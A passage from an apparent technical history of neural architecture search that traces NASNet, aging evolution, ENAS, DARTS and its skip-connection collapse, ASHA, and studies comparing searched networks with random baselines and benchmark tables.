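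NASNet matched SENet's accuracy with 23.8 billion multiply-add operations per image, against SENet's 42.3 billion. A medium-sized NASNet-A reached 80.8% with 4.9 billion operations, while Inception-v3, a hand-designed network from 2015, reached 78.8% with 5.7 billion. This second comparison may be the best evidence for the searched cell, because the two networks were trained in almost the same way and the gap amounts to 1,000 validation images. The main difference in training was ScheduledDropPath, so the cell may not account for the whole gap.

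The features NASNet learned on ImageNet were also useful for other tasks. When Zoph and colleagues built NASNet into a system for locating objects in photographs, the system scored 43.1% on the COCO benchmark, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier system. Some of that gain came from larger input images, since the system scored 40.7% at a lower resolution.

NASNet also had a clear lead among networks small enough for a phone. A small NASNet-A reached 74.0% accuracy with 564 million operations per image. Two hand-designed networks with similar operation counts, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, had reached 70.9% and 70.6%.

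That lead of 3.1 points disappeared within about two years of NASNet's release, when two hand-designed mobile networks passed it at a similar operation count. The revised version of *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reported 73.7% with the same 524 million operations as before, and 75.3% after adding squeeze-and-excitation units. The unchanged operation count suggests that most of the first improvement came from better training. Hu and colleagues also retrained MobileNet and got 71.6%, or 74.7% with their squeeze-and-excitation units added.

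NASNet was also slower than its operation count suggested. *MnasNet* (2018) reported that NASNet took 183 milliseconds per image on a phone, while the hand-designed MobileNetV2 took 75 milliseconds and reached 72.0% accuracy.

### Aging evolution

Esteban Real's group at Google searched the NASNet space with evolution instead of the controller. Their first evolution experiment had started from single-layer networks. According to Google Research, this time they wanted to know whether evolution and hand design together could do better than either alone, so every network in the starting population had random cells inside an outer structure designed by an expert.

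Their algorithm, aging evolution, works as follows:

1. Fill a population with random cells, build a network from each and train it.
2. Draw a sample of networks from the population and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's cells and make one random change, either replacing an operation or connecting an input to a different source.
4. Train the copy from scratch, measure its validation accuracy and add it to the population.
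5. Remove the oldest network in the population, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 5 is new. The group's earlier search removed the less accurate of two networks, so a network could survive indefinitely because of one lucky score. Suppose a cell usually gives 91.0% accuracy but scores 91.6% in one training run. Under the earlier rule, that network could stay in the population for the rest of the search and produce many copies. Aging evolution soon removes it, and its design survives only through descendants that must be trained from scratch. They are unlikely to repeat the lucky score, so a design lasts only if it keeps doing well when retrained.

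Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture and tested it on a toy problem. The "architectures" were strings of zeros and ones, scored by their share of zeros plus random noise. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, but aging did better on long ones, where the problem is harder. In small experiments with real networks, aging gave significantly higher accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and search space. The exception was a grayscale version of ImageNet, where the runs were extremely short.

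### How much of the record came from size

The best network from these searches, AmoebaNet-A, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9% in 2018. Most of its lead over NASNet came from making the network larger.

| Network | Design of the cell or block | Parameters | Operations per image | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | by hand | 145.8M | 42.3B | 82.7% |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 88.9M | 23.8B | 82.7% |
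| AmoebaNet-A | evolution | 86.7M | 23.1B | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | evolution | 469M | 104B | 83.9% |

At nearly the same size, the evolved network beat NASNet-A by 0.1 points, which is about as much as one network's score varies between random seeds. Real and colleagues then kept the same cell, without further search, and increased the filter setting from 190 to 448, which added 1.1 points but required 4.5 times the computation. They had no hand-designed network of that size for comparison, and they noted that so many parameters might help other models too.

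Smaller networks allow a fairer comparison with hand design. Another evolved network, AmoebaNet-C, reached 83.1% with 155 million parameters and 41.1 billion operations, both close to SENet's. SENet had scored 82.7% when AmoebaNet-C appeared, but Hu and colleagues later raised it to 83.1% by training on larger image crops. The tie may not be exact, because SENet's designers had tested it on a different version of the dataset, which is why Real and colleagues left it out of their own comparison.

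CIFAR-10 ended in much the same position. AmoebaNet-B reached 2.13% error, and Shake-Shake with squeeze-and-excitation units reached 2.12%, a difference of one image.

AmoebaNet-D combined automated search with manual design. Real and colleagues identified which mutations were still helping late in an evolutionary run, then applied more of them by hand. The resulting network won a Stanford competition for the cheapest training to a fixed ImageNet accuracy. Training it cost $49.30, 16% less than the runner-up, a ResNet on the same hardware.

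### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search compared

NASNet and AmoebaNet differed in more than their search methods, so their scores alone cannot show which method works better. Real and colleagues therefore ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search with the same search space, training code and hardware. They ran each method five times, and each run used 450 GPUs for about seven days to train 20,000 networks. The 15 runs used roughly 47,000 GPU-days in total, more than twice as many as Zoph and Le's search.

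Evolution and reinforcement learning ended with about the same accuracy. Evolution improved faster early on, reaching half of its final gain in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took, and its networks needed fewer operations. The group had tuned both methods first, but had tuned evolution, which had more combinations of settings to explore, less thoroughly.

Random search came a close third. After the best networks had been enlarged and fully trained, Elsken and colleagues put its error on CIFAR-10 at about 4%, compared with about 3.5% for the other two methods. The gap was about 2 percentage points among the small networks used during the search. Elsken and colleagues also cite a separate study in a different cell-based space, where random search had an error of 3.9% and evolution 3.75%.

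This comparison gives a rough estimate of the benefit of serial depth. With enough machines, random search can train all 20,000 networks in one round, while evolution with 450 workers needs about 44 rounds. For the same number of trials, learning from earlier results improved the finished networks by about half a point. By comparison, cutout, a single change to the training recipe, lowered the small NASNet-A's error by 0.76 points.

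The gap had been 7 points in the experiment that began with single layers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because errors were higher in that experiment and its random control worked differently. Still, one would expect a smaller gap in a search space as restricted as NASNet's.

Zoph and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their own test. After 20 epochs of training, their best network from reinforcement learning was over 1 point more accurate than the best from random search. They took this as evidence that reinforcement learning helps, but also that the space was well constructed and random search hard to beat, a baseline that later studies tested more strictly. They gave most of the credit to human design: "The main contribution of this work is the design of a novel search space". In his 2020 workshop slides, *Neural Architecture Search and Beyond*, Zoph still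 listed the need for about 10,000 training trials among the method's problems, even on what he called a "carefully designed search space".

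## How search became a thousand times cheaper, 2018 to 2019

The NASNet search trained 20,000 networks from scratch, recorded each one's accuracy and discarded the trained weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), including Zoph and Le, identified this waste as the bottleneck. Their method, ENAS, kept the weights for later candidates to reuse and completed each search in under 16 hours on a single GPU.

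### One network that contains every candidate

The earlier toy example, with four layers and three options for each, shows how weight sharing works. Its 81 chains are separate networks, but one larger network can hold all three options at every layer, for twelve operations in total. Each candidate is a path through this larger network that uses one operation per layer. The 27 paths that use the 3×3 convolution in layer 1 share its weights, so training one of them partly trains the other 26.

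ENAS alternates between two phases. One trains the shared weights while the controller stays fixed. For each batch of training images, the controller samples a candidate, and gradient training adjusts only the weights on that candidate's path. On CIFAR-10, this phase is one pass through 45,000 images in batches of 128, or about 350 updates.

In the other phase, the shared weights stay fixed and the controller learns. The controller samples candidates, and ENAS tests each on one batch of validation images. The accuracy is the reward for REINFORCE, the same rule used in Zoph and Le's first search. This phase typically lasts 2,000 steps. After 310 repetitions of both phases, the controller proposes several final candidates. ENAS scores them on a single validation batch and retrains the best one from scratch.

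This made the search much less parallel than NASNet's, which ran about 44 rounds of 450 candidates each. An ENAS search handles roughly one candidate at a time, but its controller makes about 620,000 updates in sequence, each based on a very noisy score.

The ENAS search for image cells took 11.5 hours on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. Pham and colleagues put NASNet's search at 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, roughly 3,000 times as much. With cutout, the ENAS network had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for the small NASNet-A. Pham and colleagues believed the gap arose because they had skipped the step of fully training many finalists and keeping the best. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, later ran ENAS eight times, chose the best cell after briefly retraining each, and got 2.91%, which does not support that explanation.

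On Penn Treebank, Pham and colleagues reported a perplexity of 55.8 for ENAS, which would have been a record. Liu's team got 63.1 with the released code and 58.6 when they trained the ENAS cell with their own setup. The retuned LSTM had already reached 58.3.

Sharing weights can also make a design's score misleading. Adam and Lorraine (2019), in *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques*, pointed out that shared weights must suit an average of all the sampled candidates, so a good design that needs unusual weights may score poorly. Candidates that the controller samples often also get better-trained weights, which raises their scores and leads the controller to sample them more. Adam and Lorraine also examined a controller trained to design recurrent cells and found that its internal state ended up the same after 100 different designs. It had learned which choices did well on average,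 but not which ones work well together.

### DARTS: a gradient for the architecture

ENAS still needed a controller to make all-or-nothing choices between operations. Liu and colleagues removed the controller by letting every connection use all of its possible operations at once, in proportions that gradient training can adjust.

A DARTS cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes, and each node adds up what it receives from all earlier nodes. During the search, the connection from node *i* to node *j* computes a mixture:

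$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\, o(x)$$

*O* is the set of available operations, and each operation has its own number α on each connection. The fraction, called a softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For images, DARTS offers eight operations: four convolutions, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection, and a "zero" operation that means no connection.

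Suppose a connection has only two possible operations, a convolution and a skip connection. For an input of 2, the convolution returns 5 and the skip connection returns 2. Both values of α start at 0, so each operation has a share of 0.5 and the output is 3.5.

Raising the convolution's α increases the output at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 0.75, and raising the skip connection's α decreases it at the same rate. If the loss falls by 0.4 for each unit of extra output, the gradients are −0.3 for the convolution and +0.3 for the skip connection. With a step size of 1, far larger than those used in practice, the two α values become 0.3 and −0.3. The convolution's share rises to 0.65 and the output to 3.94.

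### Two problems, one inside the other

Training now has to set both the architecture numbers α and the ordinary weights *w*. DARTS fits α on validation images and *w* on training images. This is the same two-level problem as in any architecture search, except that a continuous α replaces the list of separate architectures. To get the best weights for a given α, written *w\**(α), DARTS would have to train the whole network to completion after every small change to α. It takes a single training step instead:

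$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \approx \nabla_{\alpha} L_{val}(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha), \alpha)$$

Here ξ is the size of that step. The right-hand side estimates how the validation loss changes with α when the weights are adjusted by one training step. The search alternates between updating α with this estimate and updating *w* by ordinary training. Setting ξ to 0 takes less computation, but the estimate then leaves out how the weights would change in response to α.

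Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one weight and one α. The training loss is (*w* − α)², so the best weight is *w* = α. At that weight, the validation loss, α*w* − 2α + 1, equals (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. With ξ = 0, the search treats *w* as a constant and calculates a slope of *w* − 2, so it settles at α = *w* = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With ξ = 0.5, one training step moves the weight to α, and the search reaches α = 1.

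On CIFAR-10, the one-step version had an error of 2.76%, and the version that needed less computation had an error of 3.00%. Keeping the validation images separate also lowered the error. When Liu's team fitted α and *w* together on all the images, the error was 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the procedure.

The search ends with rounding, in which each intermediate node keeps its two strongest operations, not counting the zero operation. The two must come from different earlier nodes. In the two-operation example, rounding would keep the convolution at full strength and drop the skip connection, so the output would jump from 3.94 to 5. The finished network trains from scratch and can adapt to this change, but the search chose its operations while they were part of a mixture.

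### What DARTS found, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues ran four searches on CIFAR-10, each of which trained a small network of eight cells for 50 epochs and took a day on one GPU. They briefly retrained each resulting cell and kept the one that did best on validation images. They then built a 20-cell network from it, with 3.3 million parameters, which had an average error of 2.76% over ten training runs. Using the same training recipe, they got 2.83% with the NASNet-A cell and 3.12% with the AmoebaNet-A cell. They had found a cell about as good as these in a few GPU-days, while the searches for the other two had taken thousands.

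The standard deviation of 0.09 points reflects only the variation from training one chosen cell repeatedly. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) repeated the whole procedure five times in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, and the error averaged 2.91% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points.

On Penn Treebank, the DARTS cell reached a perplexity of 55.7 with 23 million parameters, 2.6 points better than the retuned LSTM and about level with a hand-designed LSTM that combined 15 output layers and reached 56.0. But on WikiText-2 the cell's perplexity was 69.6, worse than the retuned LSTM's 65.9. Liu's team suggested that the small dataset used for the search might explain this. Zoph and Le's recurrent cell had also lost its advantage outside Penn Treebank.

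### The collapse into skip connections

A skip connection has no weights, so a cell that consists almost entirely of skip connections can learn very little. DARTS tends to produce such cells if it runs for too long. *Stabilizing DARTS with Amended Gradient Estimation on Architectural Parameters* (2019) reports that when DARTS searched for 200 epochs instead of the usual 50, it kept only skip connections. The resulting network had an error of 6.18%, more than twice the published figure.

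DARTS can also fail without a longer search. Zela and colleagues ran it with its original settings on search spaces that should have been easier. One offered only a 3×3 separable convolution or a skip connection, the two most common operations in the published DARTS cells. DARTS chose mostly skip connections, and the error averaged 4.42%. Another space offered the same convolution or pure random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of a cell's eight operations.

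They also built a space with only 81 architectures and trained all of them in advance, so they knew which one was best. DARTS came close to it, then moved to worse architectures from about epoch 40. The validation error of the large mixed network did not get worse over the same period. Gradient descent was optimizing that mixed network, which did not guarantee a good cell after rounding.

Researchers have offered several compatible explanations. *DARTS-* (2020) notes that skip connections make any deep network easier to train, as they do in ResNet. The search favors them because they stabilize the large network, whether or not the finished cell needs so many. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *DARTS+*, blame overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 searches, the large network reached 99% accuracy on its training images but only 88% on validation images. They argue that its early cells then extract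 more useful features than its late cells, so the late cells work best when they pass those features along unchanged. Because all normal cells share one design, the search then favors skip connections in the early cells too.

Zela and colleagues studied the rounding step by measuring how sharply the validation loss curves as α changes, using the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Where the loss curves sharply, replacing a mixture with a single operation can raise the loss a lot. Across 24 architectures from one search space, this curvature had a correlation of 0.87 with test error.

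The simplest repair is to stop the search earlier. Liang and colleagues stopped it as soon as a normal cell contained two skip connections, and reported an error of 2.32% on CIFAR-10 after less than 0.4 GPU-days of search. The limit of two came from an earlier method whose designers had removed extra skip connections by hand, so this repair reintroduces human knowledge of good cells. Zela and colleagues avoided such a limit by stopping when the curvature rose sharply, which lowered the average error from 4.42% to 3.41% in the space with convolutions and skip connections.

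### Stopping weak candidates early

Researchers can also save computation while still training every candidate separately. Successive halving gives all candidates a little training, keeps the best fraction, gives those more training, and repeats. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, illustrate it with nine candidates, of which a third survive each round:

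| Round | Candidates | Training units each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The schedule uses 27 units, compared with 81 for training all nine candidates fully. If survivors continue from their saved weights instead of starting again, the total falls to 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. However, the first round may drop a candidate that learns slowly at first but would have won in the end.

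The method is harder to run on many machines because all nine candidates must finish before the best three can be chosen, so one slow candidate leaves the other machines idle. In one of Li's experiments, full training took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes.

Li and colleagues' version, ASHA (asynchronous successive halving), promotes candidates without waiting for the whole round to finish. When a machine becomes free, ASHA promotes a candidate from the top third of those that have finished a round so far. If there is none, the machine starts a new random candidate. For example, after three of the nine candidates have finished round 1, the best of the three moves on at once. Some promotions are mistakes, because better candidates finish later. Li and colleagues estimate that a first round with *n* candidates leads to about √*n* mistaken promotions, or about 100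 for 10,000 candidates.

With nine machines and no restarts, ASHA can return a fully trained winner in the time it takes to train one network. In a harder test, finding a good image network took about 700 minutes on one machine and under 25 minutes on 25 machines. The 2024 review *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* concludes that ASHA often does significantly better than synchronous versions.

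ASHA suits massive parallelism because it proposes candidates at random, without depending on earlier results. Li and colleagues argue that methods which use earlier results to choose the next candidates are inherently sequential, so they gain less from extra machines.

The largest test in the ASHA paper used 500 workers to tune a family of LSTMs based on one that Zaremba and colleagues published in 2014. ASHA found good settings in about the time needed to train one model, and it got below a perplexity of 80 about three times as fast as Google's Vizier. Its best model reached 76.6, compared with 78.4 for the hand-tuned original. By then, newer training recipes and more tuning had brought LSTMs down to about 57. The 500-worker search, which stayed within the 2014 recipe, achieved less than a tenth of that improvement.

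### Where the savings came from

The table compares search costs and CIFAR-10 errors. All the networks except the first have fewer than 5 million parameters.

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error without cutout | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's first search | 22,400 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | about 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | – | 2.55% |
| Progressive search | about 225 | 3.41% | – |
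| ENAS | 0.45 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | – | 2.76% |
| Random search, best of 24 | 4 | – | 3.29% |

The GPU-day figures don't all cover the same work. The DARTS figure includes four searches but leaves out one GPU-day for choosing among their cells and 1.5 for training the final network. With those included, DARTS used 6.5 GPU-days, about 1/300 of NASNet's compute rather than 1/500. The ENAS figure covers one search. Liu's team ran ENAS eight times, which took 4 GPU-days, the same as the four DARTS searches.

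Faster hardware explains part of the drop from 22,400 to 2,000 GPU-days, since the NASNet search ran on newer Nvidia P100s. Zoph and colleagues estimated a sevenfold gain in efficiency. If that estimate excludes hardware, the chips account for a factor of only 1.6. The split is uncertain because seven is also the ratio of the two running times, 28 days and 4 days, so the estimate may already include the faster chips.

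Hardware accounts for very little of the much larger drop from NASNet to ENAS and DARTS. The P100 and the GTX 1080 Ti belong to the same generation of Nvidia chips, so nearly all of the drop came from better search methods.

People came up with those ideas in sequence. Pham and colleagues took inspiration from evolutionary searches in which a mutated network inherited its parent's weights. In DARTS, Liu and colleagues kept the shared weights and replaced the controller, and other groups then fixed the method's failures.

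The searches that used less compute also benefited from what the earlier, larger ones had found. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* that later methods often dropped NASNet's weaker operations. ENAS's cell search chose from five operations and DARTS from eight. The savings didn't depend on a shorter list, however. ENAS also searched a space of about 10²⁹ complete networks in roughly 7 hours, and the best network it found there had an error of 3.87%, compared with 3.65% for Zoph and Le's.

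Searches kept getting faster after DARTS. The method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) is more than ten times as fast as DARTS, and by 2020 Xie and colleagues cited a CIFAR-10 search that took 0.1 GPU-days. By then, the search took less compute than training the network it found, which had taken Liu's team 1.5 GPU-days.

Both approaches were still in use in 2026. *Debiased One Shot NAS Via Density Aware Sampling* (2026) lists weight sharing among the most popular search techniques but warns that shared weights can rank candidates poorly. In their survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), Shukla, Sinha and Hamid find that methods which treat the search as a two-level problem, as DARTS does, generally beat methods that sample architectures in accuracy and efficiency. They are developing a two-level method themselves, so they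 have an interest in this conclusion.

Other researchers have tried to search without training the candidate networks. They score each untrained network in seconds, for example from its gradients at its random starting weights. *InTrain* (2026) reports that researchers developed this approach because earlier methods were unstable and took a lot of computation, but that many of the scores predict accuracy better on some datasets or search spaces than on others.

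## Tests against random baselines, 2019 to 2020

Once a search took only a few GPU-days, researchers could repeat it many times and compare it properly with random baselines. Earlier comparisons had been limited. On CIFAR-10, Pham's team compared ENAS with one random architecture, and Liu's team compared DARTS with the best of 24 random architectures. Google's more thorough comparison used five runs in the NASNet space, and random search finished about half a point behind evolution and reinforcement learning. Four studies in 2019 tried to measure how much of a searched network's accuracy came from the search.

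### Random search with a fair budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with the search space and final training procedure of DARTS and a number of GPU-days similar to its rivals'. They used ASHA, an early-stopping method they had helped develop, and trained the best quarter of candidates in each round for longer, up to 300 epochs. Early stopping cut the average training time per candidate on CIFAR-10 from about 4 GPU-hours to 19 minutes, so 9 GPU-days covered more than 700 random architectures instead of about 54.

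Li and Talwalkar also tried random search with weight sharing, which is ENAS without the controller. The program picks an architecture at random for each batch of training images. After training, it uses the shared weights to score thousands of new random architectures (5,000 in the final CIFAR-10 version) and returns the best. They ran this procedure four times, retrained the four winners from scratch and kept the best one.

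| Method | CIFAR-10 error, average of 10 seeds | CIFAR-10 error, best or only run | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published | – | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, published | 2.76% | – | 55.7 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 2.62% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 2.71% | 55.5 |

Li and Talwalkar concluded that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS. On CIFAR-10, this conclusion depends on comparing ENAS's 2.89% error with the best of ten training runs, 2.85%. The average of the ten runs was worse than ENAS, at 3.03%. On Penn Treebank the two methods were level, but the ENAS figure is doubtful. Pham's team reported a perplexity of 55.8, but Li and Talwalkar list the published figure as 56.3 and could not match even that when they retrained the published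 cell with the released code.

Random search with weight sharing did slightly better than ENAS on both datasets, which suggests that the ENAS controller contributed little. Adam and Lorraine thought that random search does about as well as ENAS because the controller's internal state is uninformative.

On CIFAR-10, DARTS still had a lower error than random search, by a quarter of a percentage point against the version with early stopping and by 0.07 points, or seven test images, against the version with weight sharing. The smaller lead may disappear when the experiments are repeated. Six runs of random search with weight sharing had average errors between 2.85% and 3.00%, with an overall mean of 2.92%, and when Zela's group repeated DARTS five times, the mean was 2.91%. On Penn Treebank, a second run of random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 56.5, one point worse than the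 first run and worse than DARTS.

The random method also needed tuning. With the settings from DARTS, its four CIFAR-10 trials averaged 3.45% error. Li and Talwalkar reduced this to 3.03% by training a larger shared network for longer, limiting the size of each weight update and scoring more candidates. They also list an ordinary LSTM, a design from 1997, which reached a perplexity of 56.3 after ASHA tuned its training settings. This random search over training settings did as well as random search over new designs.

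Li and Talwalkar also checked whether anyone could repeat published searches exactly. Exact repetition requires the search code, the code for final training, a record of any later tuning, and the random seeds. They examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018. Five came without code and none came with the seeds, so none was exactly reproducible. The published results were not necessarily wrong, since the independent run of DARTS came within 0.02 points of the published CIFAR-10 error.

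### Searches against a single random draw

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a weaker baseline, random sampling. They ran each search method with ten seeds and fully trained the architecture that each run returned. For the baseline, they trained one random architecture per seed in the same way. Besides ENAS and DARTS, they tested NAO, which learns to predict accuracy from a numerical description of an architecture and then changes the description to raise the prediction.

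| Method | Penn Treebank validation perplexity | p-value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 | 96.79 ± 0.11% | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 | 96.62 ± 0.23% | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 | 96.86 ± 0.17% | 0.00 |
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | – | 96.44 ± 0.19% | – |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the method were no different from random sampling. On Penn Treebank, no method did significantly better than random sampling, and NAO did significantly worse. A randomly sampled cell had the best perplexity in the experiment, 57.60.

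Yu and colleagues concluded that all three methods also perform about as well as random sampling on CIFAR-10, but their results are more favorable to search than that. ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by 0.35 and 0.42 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, though the DARTS lead of 0.18 points could easily be. These gains are still small, given that random sampling requires no search. BayesNAS, a more recent method, averaged 95.99%, lower than random sampling.

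Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method they drew eight random architectures from that method's own search space, trained them with its own code, and compared them with eight architectures that the method had found. They expressed the gain as

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

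where *Acc_m* is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and *Acc_r* that of the random ones. A method therefore gets no credit for a good search space or a good training recipe.

On CIFAR-10, gains over the random baseline ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. Across all 40 combinations of method and dataset, 13 gains were negative and the largest was 2.87%. Only P-DARTS, a variant of DARTS that allows at most two skip connections in a cell, beat the baseline on all five datasets. Results varied more outside CIFAR-10. ENAS, for example, did 3.44% worse than the baseline on a similar dataset with 100 classes. Yang and colleagues suggested that this was because most designers had tuned their methods on CIFAR-10.

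Researchers found evidence for three possible explanations of results like these. The search space may contain so few bad architectures that a search has little to gain. The search method may be poor at finding the better ones, or the scores that guide the search may be too unreliable for any method to use well.

### A space with few bad architectures

Yang's group drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS space and fully trained them with the matching training recipe. Their accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The published DARTS cell has an accuracy of 97.24% (2.76% error), less than one standard deviation above the average. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, between one in five and one in six random architectures would do at least as well.

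The choice of operations in the search space had little effect on accuracy. When Yang and colleagues replaced the efficient convolutions with plain ones, some as large as 11×11, accuracy across 56 random architectures changed by only 0.18 points, though they had expected much worse results. The number of cells, which people set by hand, and the training recipe both had much larger effects. The recipe accounts for the 3-point gain that Lindauer and Hutter cite. With the full recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

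These results suggest that the structure around the cell accounts for much of a network's performance, and that a random layout in a different hand-made structure might also do well. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues tested this on ImageNet in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019). They call the whole procedure that produces a network its generator. The generator in a NASNet search includes hand-written rules, such as giving every block exactly two inputs.

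Xie and colleagues built new generators from three standard models of random graphs. The best used the Watts-Strogatz model:

1. Place 32 nodes in a ring and link each to its two nearest neighbors on either side.
2. Go around the ring and, with probability 0.75, move the far end of each link to a random node.
3. Number the nodes around the ring and direct every link from the lower number to the higher, so that data flows one way.
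4. At each node, add the inputs using learned weights, apply a 3×3 separable convolution and send the result along every outgoing link.

A full network has several of these graphs in a row, each working at half the resolution of the one before. Xie and colleagues drew five networks from each generator and reported their average accuracy, without picking the best.

| Network | Wiring | Operations per image | ImageNet top-1 |
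|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | searched | 595M | 73.1% |
| NASNet-A | searched | 564M | 74.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | by hand | 585M | 74.7% |
| Random wiring | random | 583M | 74.7% |
| AmoebaNet-C | searched | 570M | 75.7% |
| ResNet-50 | by hand | 4.1B | 77.1% |
| Random wiring | random | 4.0B | 79.0% |
| ResNet-101 | by hand | 7.8B | 78.8% |
| Random wiring | random | 7.9B | 80.1% |

Among small networks, random wiring beat every searched network in the comparison except AmoebaNet-C. The gains over ResNet are harder to interpret, because the random networks had more parameters and trained with extra regularization. ResNeXt, a hand-designed successor to ResNet, was only 0.6 points behind the random networks at both sizes. The largest searched networks were more accurate than the random ones. NASNet-A reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the best random wiring, although the random networks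 used a third fewer operations and trained for less than half as long.

Human design played a large part in these random networks. Networks from the same generator had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points in most cases, but average accuracy ranged from 70.7% to 73.8% across generators in the first tests. Xie and colleagues had chosen the graph settings by trying several values, in effect a small manual search over generators. They argued that machine learning had not been automated, because people had moved from designing networks to designing generators.

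Random choices do badly in spaces that people have prepared less carefully. In Google's evolution experiment that began with single-layer networks, the control without selection reached 87.3%, about 7 points behind evolution. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) searched for networks that label every part of an image, and 20 architectures from its trained controller reliably scored higher than 20 random ones and stayed ahead after longer training.

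### Search methods compared on the same scores

Researchers can judge a search method more fairly if they know how good the best architecture in the space is. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built a space small enough that they could train every architecture in it. Its cells have up to seven nodes, including the input and output, with at most nine connections and three possible operations, which gives about 423,000 distinct architectures. The team trained each one three times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths, which took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Researchers can now look up a candidate's accuracy in a table and simulate hundreds of searches with very little computing.

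Most architectures in the table are more than 90% accurate. A cell like ResNet's reaches 93.12%, and the best reaches 94.32%. Only 11 others are statistically tied with the best, and a random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of picking one of these 12. They are rare enough to make a search worthwhile.

Ying and colleagues ran each of several search methods 500 times on the same table of scores, so the differences in results came from the methods. Aging evolution and two methods that fit a statistical model to earlier results did best. They overtook random search after about 25 architectures, matched its final accuracy in a fifth of the time and kept improving. Another method that fit a model to earlier results did no better than random search. Reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than the best methods, even after the team replaced its LSTM controller with a simple table of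 probabilities, which did better.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, measured what remained to be gained:

| How the architecture was chosen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random search, 2,000 architectures | 93.66% |
| Aging evolution, 2,000 architectures | 93.97% |
| Highest validation score of all 423,000 | 94.18% |
| Highest test accuracy in the table | 94.32% |

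The 94.18% is the average result of training every architecture once and choosing the one with the highest validation accuracy. It is lower than the best architecture's 94.32% because one validation score does not perfectly predict test accuracy. A better search method could therefore be expected to recover about 0.52 of the 0.66 points between random search and the best architecture.

Wen and colleagues tested a search method with only two rounds of training, each of which can run fully in parallel. They trained 172 random architectures, fitted a model to the results to predict accuracy from a network's layout, and then trained the architectures with the highest predictions. With about 220 trained networks, the method matched the test accuracy that evolution reached after training 5,000. They adapted the predictor to this benchmark by adding a filter for bad architectures after looking at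 the first sample. But in a much larger space of ImageNet networks, the method also clearly beat random search and found an architecture as accurate as one from a leading weight-sharing method.

### Scores that put candidates in the wrong order

ENAS, DARTS and NAO do not normally have accurate scores to work with, because all three rely on weight sharing. Yu and colleagues tested how well shared weights rank architectures. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of architectures:

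$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and shared weights give B, A, C. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3.

To find the true ranking of the cells, Yu and colleagues trained 32 small recurrent cells separately, ten times each, and used NAS-Bench-101 for the image cells. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) did the same for a space of 64 image cells.

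| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights and true order, 32 recurrent cells | −0.004 | 50% |
| Shared weights and true order, NAS-Bench-101 | 0.195 | 60% |
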